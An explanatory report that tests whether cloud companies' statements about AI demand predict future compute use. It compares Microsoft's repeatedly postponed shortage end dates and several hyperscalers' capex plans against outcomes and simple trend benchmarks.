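# Can cloud companies' AI demand forecasts be trusted as a guide to future compute needs?

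## What do cloud leaders say about AI demand, and what would make it a leading indicator?

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle do this from very large data centres around the world. Analysts call companies that build on this scale hyperscalers, and usually include Meta, although it builds mainly for its own products. AI now drives most of that building, because training an AI model and running it for millions of users take a great deal of compute. Compute here means computing capacity for AI, measured in chips, operations per second, chip-hours or the electrical power the chips draw.

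On quarterly earnings calls, the heads of these companies report their results and take questions from financial analysts. For many quarters they have said that customers want more AI compute than they can supply. They also give spending plans, totals of signed contracts and growth forecasts. Analysts expected Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta to invest a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Outsiders listen closely because no official statistic records how much AI compute the world uses, while each provider can at least see its own share. That does not mean the providers can predict how much compute people will use in the future.

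### The speakers and their business

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, speaks for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which had sales of $46 billion in the three months to September 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and chief financial officer, Amy Hood, report on the Azure cloud. Azure took in $33.2 billion in the same months, and this was the first time Microsoft had given its revenue for a single quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Thomas Kurian runs Google Cloud, which had sales of $30.7 billion. He does not usually join Alphabet's earnings call, but he did in October 2026, when his unit's sales had doubled in a year (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Oracle is smaller and has made much the same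 claims. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, said in March 2025 that Oracle was still turning customers away or putting them off.

A cloud company pays for buildings and chips up front and earns the money back over years by charging customers to use them. Some customers pay by the hour, or by the amount of text a model processes, and can stop when they like. Others commit to a minimum for years ahead. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that AWS keeps some capacity for customers without commitments, even though Jassy says its large committed capacity is largely sold out through 2027. The biggest committed buyers are frontier model companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models. Nadella is wary of relying on them. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told analysts in October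 that growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" is not a business.

Revenue does not rise in proportion to compute use. A firm that buys its staff seats for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, pays the same for each seat however much the employee uses it. During 2026 Microsoft added usage charges on top of seat fees, and revenue from those charges tracks compute use more closely. Google now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install in their own data centres. These sales raise Google Cloud's revenue, although Google does not run the machines. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, also need ordinary storage and databases, as Kurian pointed out, so some of the revenue that AI brings in is for services that do not use AI chips.

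### Five kinds of statement

The simplest claim an executive can make is that capacity is constrained, meaning that customers want more compute than the provider can deliver at current prices. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in July 2026 that Amazon would not have enough capacity for all the demand it had that year, and that he believed the same would be true in 2027. An executive can make this kind of claim without saying how large the shortfall is.

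Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and servers, and capex guidance is a company's published forecast of its own capex. Amazon's guidance for 2026 is $220 billion, up from the $128 billion it spent in 2025. This is only a rough guide to how many chips Amazon will buy, because the total also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio pointed out, and because some components have become more expensive. Millward put the extra cost of memory and other such components at $20 billion, as much as the whole increase in guidance that Amazon announced in July.

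Backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations (RPO), is revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has not yet earned. Microsoft's was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Signed contracts are firmer evidence of demand than a remark about eager customers. But the total includes Microsoft's other business products along with Azure, and it is measured in dollars, so it doesn't show how many machines the contracts will require.

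Cloud companies also give near-term growth guidance. In July, Microsoft (2026) forecast that Azure's revenue would grow by about 45% in the following quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects. Hood reminded analysts that the growth rate can shift with the timing of new capacity. She also said that Azure had quickly sold the extra capacity it brought into service early in the spring quarter. When a provider can sell all the capacity it adds, its revenue guidance is largely a forecast of how much it will add, so even accurate guidance may reveal little about how much customers want.

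Long-range forecasts commit the speaker to the least. In October Jassy said that AWS would become a business with more than $1 trillion in yearly sales within five to ten years. Amazon (2026) put AWS's current annual sales rate at $184 billion. AWS would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or about 18% a year to reach it in ten. Jassy's forecast would be correct at either growth rate, but the two imply very different amounts of compute.

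### Wanted, ordered, installed and used

"Demand" in these statements can refer to any of four quantities. Compute wanted is what customers would use at today's prices if they could get it. Nobody observes it directly, and it changes when prices do. Compute ordered is what customers have asked or signed for. Compute installed is what is set up in a data centre with power and a network connection. Compute used, or compute consumption, is the work machines do in a given period, and it matters most here.

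An invented case shows how much the four can differ. An AI company needs 100 megawatts of compute this year. Fearing delays, it orders 80 megawatts from each of two cloud providers and plans to cancel what it does not need. These are duplicate orders, meaning requests placed with several suppliers for the same need. The providers install only 60 megawatts between them, and 10 of those are down for set-up and repairs. The next year, better software cuts the company's need to 90 megawatts. It cancels 40 megawatts of its orders, and the providers install the rest of what it ordered.

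| Megawatts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Ordered (total) | 160 | 120 | −25% |
| Installed | 60 | 120 | +100% |
| Used | 50 | 90 | +80% |

In the first year, the company has 50 megawatts of unmet demand, meaning capacity it would use at current prices but can't get. The two providers honestly count a shortage of 100 megawatts when they compare their orders with their installed capacity. In the second year, the company orders less and wants less capacity, but its use rises by 80% because it receives machines it requested a year earlier. An analyst who watched only the orders would have predicted a decline in use. By then 30 megawatts are idle, but the providers' revenue won't reflect this if the contracts require the company to pay for unused capacity.

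Each of these gaps exists in the real industry. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't install because it had no finished buildings to plug them into. Installed chips can also go unused while the cloud company still gets paid. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud compute and owes much of that however little its customers use its models. Those customers can mostly cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The cloud companies can therefore book revenue from Anthropic with some confidence, but how much the chips get used depends on customers who have promised almost nothing.

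The five kinds of statement refer to different quantities. A shortage report compares how much compute is wanted, or sometimes only how much is ordered, with how much is installed. Backlog reflects orders, and capex guidance reflects future installation. Near-term revenue guidance comes closest to reflecting use, but only where customers pay by use. No hyperscaler's guidance directly forecasts compute consumption, so anyone who wants such a forecast has to derive it.

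### Four tests of a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes before the thing it is used to predict and improves the prediction. This definition implies four tests for an executive's statement.

To be a leading indicator, a cloud company's statement about AI demand has to come early enough for the decision it informs. A shortage report describes current conditions, so it leads compute use only if the missing capacity arrives later and customers still want it by then. Backlog covers a longer period. Microsoft's contracts had an average duration of 2.3 years in July, and the company expected to earn about 30% of the total within twelve months.

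To be a leading indicator, cloud executives' forecasts have to get the direction of demand right. This is easy in a boom, when anyone who predicts growth every year will be right until the boom ends. Only a slowdown or fall in demand can show which executives can foresee a change and which always predict growth.

To be a leading indicator, a forecast has to be accurate about size and dates. In the summer of 2025, Hood told investors that Microsoft expected its supply constraints to ease in the fiscal year ending June 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that she had dropped that date by October, and in July 2026 she still said demand exceeded supply. Demand had stayed strong, but anyone who had relied on her date for the end of the shortage would have planned wrongly.

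Finally, a forecast has to add information that extending the past trend would not provide. If compute use has doubled every year and an executive forecasts another doubling, the forecast may prove exactly right but add nothing, since the past trend already predicts the same result.

Two measures make the last two tests exact. Forecast error is the actual figure divided by the forecast, minus one:

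error = (actual ÷ forecast) − 1

The error is negative when the outcome falls short of the forecast and positive when it exceeds it. In July Microsoft forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the next quarter, but spent $45.2 billion. If we take $50 billion as the forecast, the error is 45.2 ÷ 50 − 1, or −9.6%. Herrera reported that Hood attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so this negative error is not evidence of weaker demand.

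Skill is the reduction in error against a simple benchmark, with both errors taken without their signs:

skill = 1 − (size of the forecast's error ÷ size of the benchmark's error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one no better than the benchmark, and a negative number means a worse one. Azure's revenue grew by 43% over the year to the June quarter, and a simple benchmark repeats that rate for the next quarter. Microsoft's guidance was 45%, and actual growth was 48%. Excluding exchange-rate effects, revenue was 2.1% above the level implied by the guidance and 3.5% above the benchmark, which gives a skill of about 0.4. One quarter proves very little, since luck can produce a 0.4 as easily as insight can. A fair verdict needs many forecasts and a benchmark fixed in advance, because a critic who picks the benchmark afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

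### Who relies on the statements

Companies make these statements to investors and hedge them. Microsoft opened its July call by warning that results could differ materially from its predictions and that it took on no duty to update them. Other people still rely on these forecasts, and an error harms each of them in a different way.

AI forecasters, who estimate how capable AI systems will become and when, use future compute as one of their main inputs. If they overestimate it, they predict new abilities too early, and people who act on the forecast waste effort or stop trusting the next one. If they underestimate it, society has less time to prepare than it thought. Chip factories take years to build, so chip makers who are too optimistic end up with idle plants and unsold stock, while those who are too cautious lose sales to rivals and leave everyone else short of chips.

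If utilities and grid operators overestimate demand, households may end up paying for power stations and transmission lines that last for decades and that no data centre needs. If they underestimate it, finished data centres have to wait for a connection, and electricity prices can rise for everybody. Both errors also affect governments indirectly. Governments that expect too much demand can give away tax breaks and land for a boom that does not come, while those that expect too little can lack the permits, rules or trained officials they need when demand grows.

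The cloud companies can change course more easily than most of these people. When an analyst asked Hood in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, she answered that chips and other short-lived equipment make up most of the cost and have fairly short lead times. If demand changes, "you just slow down" the buying, and the timing of many buildings can change too. That answer makes sense for a shareholder, but it doesn't help a utility that has already built a power line to the site. Capex guidance can thus be honest, and prudent for the company that makes it, but still be a poor basis for someone else's thirty-year investment.

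How far these statements can be trusted may therefore depend on the kind of statement and the horizon. A chip maker deciding how many processors to ship next quarter can compare capex and growth guidance with its own order book, and will learn within months how accurate the guidance was. A grid planner choosing a line for 2033 needs a figure for that year, and only the long-range forecast, of the five kinds of statement, reaches that far. Jassy would be right if growth were either 18% or 40% a year, but after seven years the higher rate would produce a cloud business more than three times as large as the lower one.

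## When a cloud company reports a shortage, what has followed?

A shortage report is little help to a planner estimating compute needs for 2033, but outsiders can check it within months, because a provider that is truly short of compute should fill new capacity soon after switching it on. Microsoft has also repeatedly told analysts when it expected its shortage to end. Most of those dates have passed, so its record is a good test of how much a forecaster can learn from such reports.

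### Use is the smaller of demand and capacity

Customers cannot use machines that do not exist, and a provider cannot make them use machines they do not want. In any period, then:

use = the smaller of demand and capacity

Suppose a provider has 100 units of capacity this year and its customers want 130. They use all 100, and the provider truthfully reports a shortage. Next year it has 150 units. If demand has grown to 200, customers use all 150 and the shortage grows from 30 units to 50. If demand has stayed at 130, the shortage is over and 20 units stand idle. In both cases, an outsider in the first year sees full data centres and an executive who says demand exceeds supply.

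From that report, the outsider can conclude that demand is above 100, but it could be 101 or 300. The report doesn't show how large the shortage is or how long it will last.

A reported shortage helps a forecaster decide what to study. While the shortage lasts, use can grow only as fast as new capacity is added. If capacity rises from 100 to 150 in the second year, use rises by 50% whether demand is 200 or 400. Someone predicting next year's use should therefore study buildings, power connections and chip deliveries, and needs an estimate of demand mainly to judge when the shortage will end. If demand stays at 130, use will be 13% below the 150 that a forecaster would have predicted from the construction schedule.

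The rule applies separately to each kind of machine in each place. If two data centres have 50 units each, and customers want 80 units from one and 20 from the other, total demand and total capacity are both 100, but customers can use only 70. The provider has a real shortage at the first site and 30 idle units at the second. Microsoft had a mild case of this in the spring of 2024. It was short of AI capacity, while customers in a few European countries used less of its ordinary cloud services than it had expected (Microsoft, 2024). As a result, Azure's growth came in at the bottom of the forecast range. Nadella says he wants a "fungible" fleet, meaning machines that can serve any customer and many kinds of work. Such a fleet should keep these mismatches small.

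Software also affects capacity. Microsoft (2025) reported in October that it had raised the output of each chip by more than 30% in one quarter for two of the most widely used AI models. A gain like that lets a provider serve more customers with the same number of chip-hours.

### Why the price does not rise until the shortage ends

In a textbook market, the provider would raise its price until demand matched supply. In the example, a high enough price would cut demand from 130 to 100, ending the shortage even though customers would use as much compute as before. A reported shortage therefore depends partly on the seller's pricing, and it can end without a fall in use.

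Cloud companies mostly ration capacity instead of raising prices. Many customers have contracts that already fix the price. Prices in new contracts can change, and Hood said in July 2026 that Microsoft was letting them reflect its higher costs. But she also said that in the long run prices have to work for customers as well as for Microsoft. A provider that sharply raises a customer's prices during a shortage may lose that customer's spending on databases, storage and software subscriptions for years afterwards.

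Rationing also lets the provider choose its customers. In October 2024 Microsoft was turning away companies that wanted to rent bare GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, to train models (Microsoft, 2024). Nadella said that many of them were technology firms spending venture capital, and that he preferred to serve businesses already using AI. When an analyst asked him a year later about talk that another hyperscaler had taken business from Microsoft, Nadella said that Microsoft refused some demand it could have served because that demand was too concentrated in one customer, place or type of service. Whenever it did so, he said, "the day after, I feel better". Customers that Microsoft refuses can go elsewhere, so demand that one provider leaves unmet may not be unmet worldwide.

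The provider's own staff and products compete for the same machines. For a company that uses part of its own capacity, the rule becomes:

customers' use = the smaller of customers' demand and (capacity − what the provider keeps)

If a provider's capacity rises from 100 to 150 units while its own use rises from 20 to 50, the capacity left for customers grows from 80 to 100. Cloud customers can use only 25% more, even though total use is up by 50%.

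Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company gave priority to its own applications, such as Copilot, the programming service GitHub and its security products, and then to its researchers and product engineers. Most of the revenue lost to the shortage was Azure's. She could not say how much, only that Azure's figure "could be higher". On the January 2026 call, she said that Azure, which had just grown by 39%, would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that Microsoft had brought into service over the previous two quarters.

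Azure's growth can therefore understate growth in the compute Microsoft uses, which is what AI forecasters want to know. Dividing capacity between Azure and Microsoft's own teams can also prolong the shortage. Researchers who train AI models can use almost any number of chips, so a company that employs them may always find a use for spare capacity. In April 2026, Hood expected Microsoft's own needs to keep competing with Azure's even as more machines arrived.

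### Microsoft's receding end date

The table lists what Microsoft's executives told analysts about how long the shortage would last, along with Azure's year-over-year growth in the quarter they had just reported.

| Call | Expected length of the shortage | Azure growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Through December 2024 | 29% |
| October 2024 | Supply and demand to match better in January–June 2025 | 33% |
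| January 2025 | Roughly in balance by the end of June 2025 | 31% |
| April 2025 | Some AI shortage beyond June 2025 | 33% |
| July 2025 | Through December 2025 | 39% |
| October 2025 | Through at least June 2026 | 40% |
| April 2026 | Through at least December 2026 | 40% |
| July 2026 | No date | 43% |
| October 2026 | Demand still above supply | 48% |

The increase from 29% to 33% comes mostly from a change of definition. In July 2024 Microsoft forecast growth of 28% to 29% for the following quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects. It then changed how it groups its products for reporting, and its forecast for the same quarter became 33%. The figures after this change are easier to compare with one another.

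Microsoft has repeatedly pushed back the date when it expects supply to meet demand. In October 2024, Nadella said he felt "pretty good" about the two matching up in the first half of 2025, and in January 2025 Hood said they would balance at the end of June. That October she said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." In April 2026, the company moved the date to the end of the year at the earliest (Microsoft, 2026). Three months later, Hood gave no estimate (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft*).

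Microsoft's statement that the shortage would last "through at least June 2026" was correct, since the shortage lasted longer than that. Forecasting a minimum length is safer than forecasting an end date, and Microsoft switched to minimum lengths as its forecasts of relief failed. Its executives were right each time they said the shortage would last another few months, but it did not then end as they predicted. A forecaster who assumed at every call that Microsoft would still be short at the next one would have been right throughout, so Microsoft's dates for relief were no improvement on that assumption.

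The shortage changed over these two years. In July 2024 the shortage Hood described was in AI capacity. AI services accounted for 8 of the 29 percentage points of Azure's growth, so most of the growth came from parts of the business that were not short. By October 2025 demand exceeded supply "across workloads", and in April 2026 Microsoft was trying to add ordinary processors and storage faster, as well as GPUs. The bottleneck also moved. Hood said that for several years Microsoft had lacked space and power for its chips more than the chips themselves. Microsoft may have relieved some of these bottlenecks while others appeared, so the table does not necessarily show one long shortage.

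Hood's second forecast, made in July 2024, was much more accurate. She expected Azure's growth to pick up between January and June 2025, when new AI capacity would arrive. Growth was 33% and 31% in the two quarters before that period, then 33% and 39% in the two quarters within it. The capacity arrived and customers paid for more of it, but Microsoft was still short at the end of June. A forecaster who relied on the construction plan would have got the direction of growth right. But assuming that the shortage would end in June 2025, and that weaker demand would limit use from then on, would probably have produced a forecast that was too low.

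### Did Microsoft misjudge demand or supply?

A shortage can last longer than a company predicted because customers want more than it expected or because machines arrive late. Capacity limits compute use during a shortage, so if extra demand is the cause, use will still be about as high as the company's building plan implied. It will be lower if the machines are late.

Microsoft had counted on capacity leased from other companies for the last three months of 2024, but some of it was delayed. Hood blamed this for most of the one- or two-point slowdown in growth that she forecast that October. Late deliveries from outside suppliers came up again in October 2026.

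There is more evidence from the spring of 2025 onward that Microsoft underestimated demand. In April, Hood said data centres were opening as planned while demand was growing a bit faster. In October, she said contracts and product use were both accelerating faster than Microsoft had expected.

Events in 2026 are better evidence of why the dates slipped than Hood's explanations are. Microsoft opened its large Wisconsin data centre six weeks early that April. It forecast that Azure would grow 39% to 40% in the June quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects, and Azure grew 43%. Hood credited earlier deliveries and more efficient use of existing machines. If late supply were the main reason for the slipping dates, Azure should have grown more slowly than forecast, because customers cannot use machines that have not arrived. Microsoft was still short even though supply had exceeded its plans, which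 means that customers or its own teams wanted more than it had allowed for.

This test is imperfect because a company that sets cautious growth forecasts will often beat them regardless of supply. Part of the June result also came from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI programming assistant, which began charging by use that month, a change that can raise revenue without new machines. Even so, delays alone cannot explain why a shortage continued after a run of early deliveries.

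Much of the unexpected demand may also have come from very few decisions. The day before the October 2025 call, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A survey of ordinary business customers could not have predicted that figure. Because a few frontier model companies can change total demand this much, forecasting when supply will catch up depends partly on predicting what contracts they will sign.

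### Amazon, Google and Oracle

Amazon's record looks similar, although it has given fewer dates. In February 2025 Jassy said that AWS, which had just grown by 19%, could be growing faster if it had more capacity. He said the causes included slow chip deliveries and limited power, and he expected the constraints to ease in the second half of 2025.

AWS did add a lot of capacity, about 3.8 gigawatts of power in the twelve months to October 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Its growth rose to 20.2%, the fastest in 11 quarters. But capacity was still short. Jassy said on that call that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could bring it in, according to Constellation Research. By early 2026 AWS was growing by 28%, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and in the June quarter it grew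 by 37%. That July, Jassy predicted that the shortage would last through 2027 and called the demand he already had for 2028 "striking", Millward reported.

By October 2026, Jassy was talking about sales instead of shortages. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes him saying on a podcast that AWS's capacity was sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 was sold too. This excluded capacity kept for customers without commitments, who rent servers through EC2 or pay to run AI models through Bedrock.

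"Sold out" means that customers have signed orders for all the machines AWS plans to have, many of which it has not yet installed. The claim therefore covers a period a year or more further ahead than an ordinary shortage report does. But it does not show how much demand remains unmet, or how much customers will use what they have bought.

Amazon has made the same kind of claim about Trainium, its own line of AI chips. In 2026 it said the second generation was largely sold out, the third was nearly sold out, and customers had reserved a significant share of the fourth, which was still about 18 months from general availability. These statements may reflect the decisions of very few buyers. In October 2025 Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, said Trainium2 had "a small number of very large customers". If one of them changed its plans, a sold-out chip could quickly become available again.

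Customers without commitments, the exception in Jassy's account, can check it by trying to rent a server. InfoQ reported that engineers discussing his remarks had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers on demand, and that some had run into similar limits at other providers. These are anecdotes, and servers may be unavailable in one region while others sit unused elsewhere. But they come from buyers, who gain nothing by making AWS look popular. They also suggest that the shortage at Amazon had spread beyond AI chips, as it had at Microsoft.

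If Jassy is right that AWS will stay short of capacity through 2027, its building plan can serve as a forecast of compute use. He said in October 2025 that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027. In that case, customers' compute use, measured in power, should also roughly double over those two years. If demand falls below capacity before the end of 2027, use will grow by less.

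Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, also said in February 2025 that Google Cloud had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity, and in October 2025 she expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Google Cloud was growing by 30% a year when she made the first statement and 34% when she made the second. A year later its sales had doubled, and Kurian spoke of "extraordinary demand" for its TPU chips. That phrase is weaker evidence of a shortage than Ashkenazi's statements, because Google could have extraordinary demand and still meet all of it. The doubled sales also include complete AI systems sold to customers, so Google's own compute may have grown by less.

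Oracle's cloud growth also sped up after it reported a shortage. When Catz said in March 2025 that Oracle was turning customers away or making them wait, its cloud infrastructure revenue was growing by 49% a year. In the quarter to November 2025, it grew by 68%.

Adding these companies' shortages together could count the same demand twice. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was leasing AI capacity from others because it had fallen behind, and an analyst named Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, as examples. A customer waiting for Azure could therefore also lengthen the queue at Oracle. Duplicate orders may inflate the total further. The four companies' reports also aren't independent evidence, since the companies share some of their largest customers and all sell into the same boom. So far in this boom, none of the four has reported a shortage and soon afterwards found itself with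 too much capacity. That is reassuring, but the period since 2024 cannot show how often such reports mislead at the end of a boom.

### Did customers fill the new capacity?

Revenue is the best evidence that the reported shortages were real. In the March quarter of 2026, Microsoft brought capacity into service earlier than planned, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said that customers consumed more AI and other services as a result. In the next quarter, extra capacity was "quickly monetized". This is what should happen in a shortage, because if Microsoft had already been meeting all the demand, the machines it installed early would have stood idle until new customers arrived.

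Microsoft's AI growth also suggests that its capacity was being used. In October 2025 the company planned to expand its AI capacity by more than 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026. By the March quarter, its annualised AI revenue had grown by 123%. The periods differ slightly, and the revenue includes Copilot seat fees, which don't depend on how much customers use the product. Still, revenue would be unlikely to grow faster than capacity if many machines were idle.

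Amazon's figures are less clear. Its power capacity doubled between 2022 and the autumn of 2025, but AWS's quarterly sales rose by only about 60%, from $20.5 billion to $33 billion. Customers may have left some of the new capacity unused, but sales could also have lagged because the price of computing fell, AI machines earn less per watt than older services, or AWS had only just connected much of the new power. We can't distinguish between these explanations from revenue alone.

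Capacity is "monetized" when customers pay for it, even if they don't keep the chips busy. So Microsoft's report of higher consumption in April 2026 is better evidence of use than either company's remarks about earning money from new capacity.

If Azure's growth had stalled after Microsoft opened data centres on schedule, that would have shown that customers were not waiting for them and that the shortage claim was false. Wide discounts on machines that a provider called scarce would be equally strong evidence against a shortage, as would falling rental prices for the same chips at other providers.

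Microsoft's cancelled leases turned out to be a poor test of its claim to be short of capacity, because a company can give up sites it does not want while it is short of capacity elsewhere. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled American data centre leases amounting to a couple of hundred megawatts. Many investors took this as a sign that it had too much capacity. In that case, new machines should have added little to revenue, but Azure's growth rose from 31% to 39% within two quarters.

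Other versions of the claim are nearly impossible to disprove. A provider that never gives the size of its shortage can truthfully report one when it lacks a few machines in a single region. It can also keep customers waiting by giving more chips to its own researchers. To rule these out, outsiders would need to know what share of a company's chips is busy, how much capacity customers have requested but not received, and how much the company keeps for itself. In July 2026, when Microsoft reported another gigawatt of new capacity, Foley noted that the company gave no new figure for how much went to its own products and how much to its biggest Azure customers.

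## How accurate have spending plans and growth forecasts been?

Spending plans and revenue guidance are easier to check than shortage reports because they contain numbers and dates. From 2024 to 2026, hyperscalers mostly spent more than they first planned, and Azure mostly grew faster than Microsoft had forecast. But for 2025, assuming the previous year's growth would repeat would have predicted total capital spending better than the companies' own first figures did.

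### Yearly capex plans

The table gives each company's first dollar figure for a calendar year, its later revisions, and what it spent or now expects to spend. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' earnings statements. The error is how far the outcome differs from the first figure, using the midpoint where the company gave a range.

| Calendar year | First figure ($bn) | Revisions ($bn) | Actual or latest ($bn) | Error |
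|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2024 | 75 (October) | none | 78 | +4% |
| Amazon 2025 | 105 (February) | 118, 125 | 128 | +22% |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 (February) | 220 | 220 | +10% so far |
| Alphabet 2024 | at least 48 (April) | none | 52.5 | +9% |
| Alphabet 2025 | 75 (February) | 85, 91–93 | 91.4 | +22% |
| Alphabet 2026 | 175–185 (February) | 180–190, 195–205 | 195–205 | +11% so far |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 (October 2023) | 30–37, 35–40, 37–40, 38–40 | 39.2 | +21% |
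| Meta 2025 | 60–65 (January) | 64–72, 66–72, 70–72 | 72.2 | +16% |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 (January) | 125–145, 130–145 | up to 145 | +10% so far |
| Microsoft 2026 | 190 (April) | 175, 170 | 170 | −11% so far |

Amazon's first figure for 2025, about $105 billion, is calculated from quarterly spending. Amazon gave no total, but told investors in February 2025 that the $26.3 billion it had spent in the previous quarter was a fair guide to each quarter of the year. Alphabet's first figure for 2024 is also a sum of quarters, and is a minimum. At the start of 2024 both companies had said only that capex would rise. Amazon's 4% error for that year is weak evidence that it forecasts well, because it gave the figure in October, when it had already spent most of the money.

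The 2025 spending plans were all too low, by 16% to 22%. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have since raised their 2026 plans. Amazon went from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). That increased its planned growth over 2025 from 56% to 72%. 李 (2026), in *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨*, reported that Alphabet had added $15 billion to its guidance in July and that Meta had raised the midpoint of its guidance by $2.5 billion. Amazon attributed its increase mainly to higher memory chip prices, so spending can exceed a plan without adding any compute.

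Microsoft is the exception. It gave no dollar total for capex in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026, and its forecasts are easy to misread because its fiscal year runs from July to June. Capex rose 58% to $88 billion in fiscal 2025. In July 2025, chief financial officer Amy Hood expected growth to slow in fiscal 2026, but in October she forecast faster growth. Capex for fiscal 2026 came to about $145 billion, up 65%.

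In April 2026, with one quarter already over, Microsoft forecast spending of $190 billion for calendar 2026. In July it lowered the forecast to $175 billion, entirely because it changed how it accounts for leases. In October it lowered it again, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late. Measured from the restated $175 billion, the error so far is −3%. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), wrongly presented the July change as a real cut and assigned it to fiscal 2027 instead of calendar 2026.

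### Company plans, analysts and a simple trend

Companies' spending plans were more accurate than Wall Street analysts' estimates, as one would expect, since companies decide their own spending. *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs Research, 2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus, meaning the average of analysts' estimates, implied that hyperscalers would raise capex by about 20%. The actual rise was more than 50% each time. In December 2025 the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, but four companies alone now expect to spend over $700 billion.

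The companies' forecasts did less well against a simple trend, which assumes that spending grows at the same rate as the year before. Alphabet's spending rose 63%, from $32.3 billion in 2023 to $52.5 billion in 2024. The same growth rate would have taken it to $85 billion in 2025. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion that year, which was closer to the trend than to its own first forecast of $75 billion.

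| Error | Company's first figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2025 | +22% | +1% |
| Alphabet 2025 | +22% | +7% |
| Meta 2025 | +16% | +32% |
| All three, 2025 | +20% | +9% |
| Amazon 2026 so far | +10% | +5% |
| Alphabet 2026 so far | +11% | +26% |
| Meta 2026 so far | +10% | +3% |
| All three, 2026 so far | +10% | +11% |

For the three companies' total spending in 2025, the first announced plans have a skill of about −1.2, meaning their error was more than twice that of the trend. For 2026 the skill is close to zero. In both years, the trend alone would have predicted total hyperscaler spending about as well as the companies' first announcements, or better.

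Extrapolating from the previous year's trend would have given a poor forecast for 2024. Amazon and Meta had cut capex in 2023 and Alphabet had barely raised it, so the trend pointed to flat or falling spending. All three companies told investors that they would spend more, and their capex then rose by 40% to 63%. Executives know about a change in plans before it shows up in spending data. Capex guidance may therefore be most useful when spending is about to change direction, even if it adds little while a boom continues.

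### Why spending misses the plan

Spending has mostly exceeded the plan because companies kept ordering during the year. A hyperscaler that publishes a plan in February has already started most of the buildings it will open by December, but it can still order more processors to put in them. Hood gave this reason in October 2025, saying Microsoft was buying more GPUs and CPUs because demand was accelerating and its backlog was growing. Such upward revisions provide some evidence about demand, but only a few months before the machines arrive.

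Spending falls short of forecasts mainly when something arrives late. The clearest case is the September 2026 quarter, when late deliveries from other companies helped leave Microsoft's capex at $45.2 billion, almost 10% below its forecast. Analysts were no more accurate. *Microsoft's $5.5B Capex Miss Hammers Neocloud Shares* (Scott, 2026) reports that capex was $5.5 billion below their expectations, which implies a consensus of about $50.7 billion, close to Microsoft's own forecast. Extending the recent trend would have been less accurate than either forecast. Capex in the June quarter had been 69% higher than a year earlier, and the same growth in the September quarter would have meant $59 billion.

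One late delivery can noticeably change a quarter's capex. When Microsoft leases a data centre on terms that count as capex, it records the whole value of the lease on the day the lease starts. If a $5 billion lease starts on 1 October instead of 30 September, $5 billion of capex moves into the next quarter, although customers wait only one extra day. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to a quarterly miss than to an annual one.

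Customers can also cause delays. IREN, a specialist AI cloud, had planned to reach annualized revenue of $4 billion by the end of 2026. It moved that target to January 2027, or possibly the end of February, citing supplier scheduling and a design change by an unnamed customer. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) adds that, according to a separate CNBC report, Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment at IREN, which pushed the start of some capacity into the same two months. If so, part of Microsoft's missing capacity was late because of its own request.

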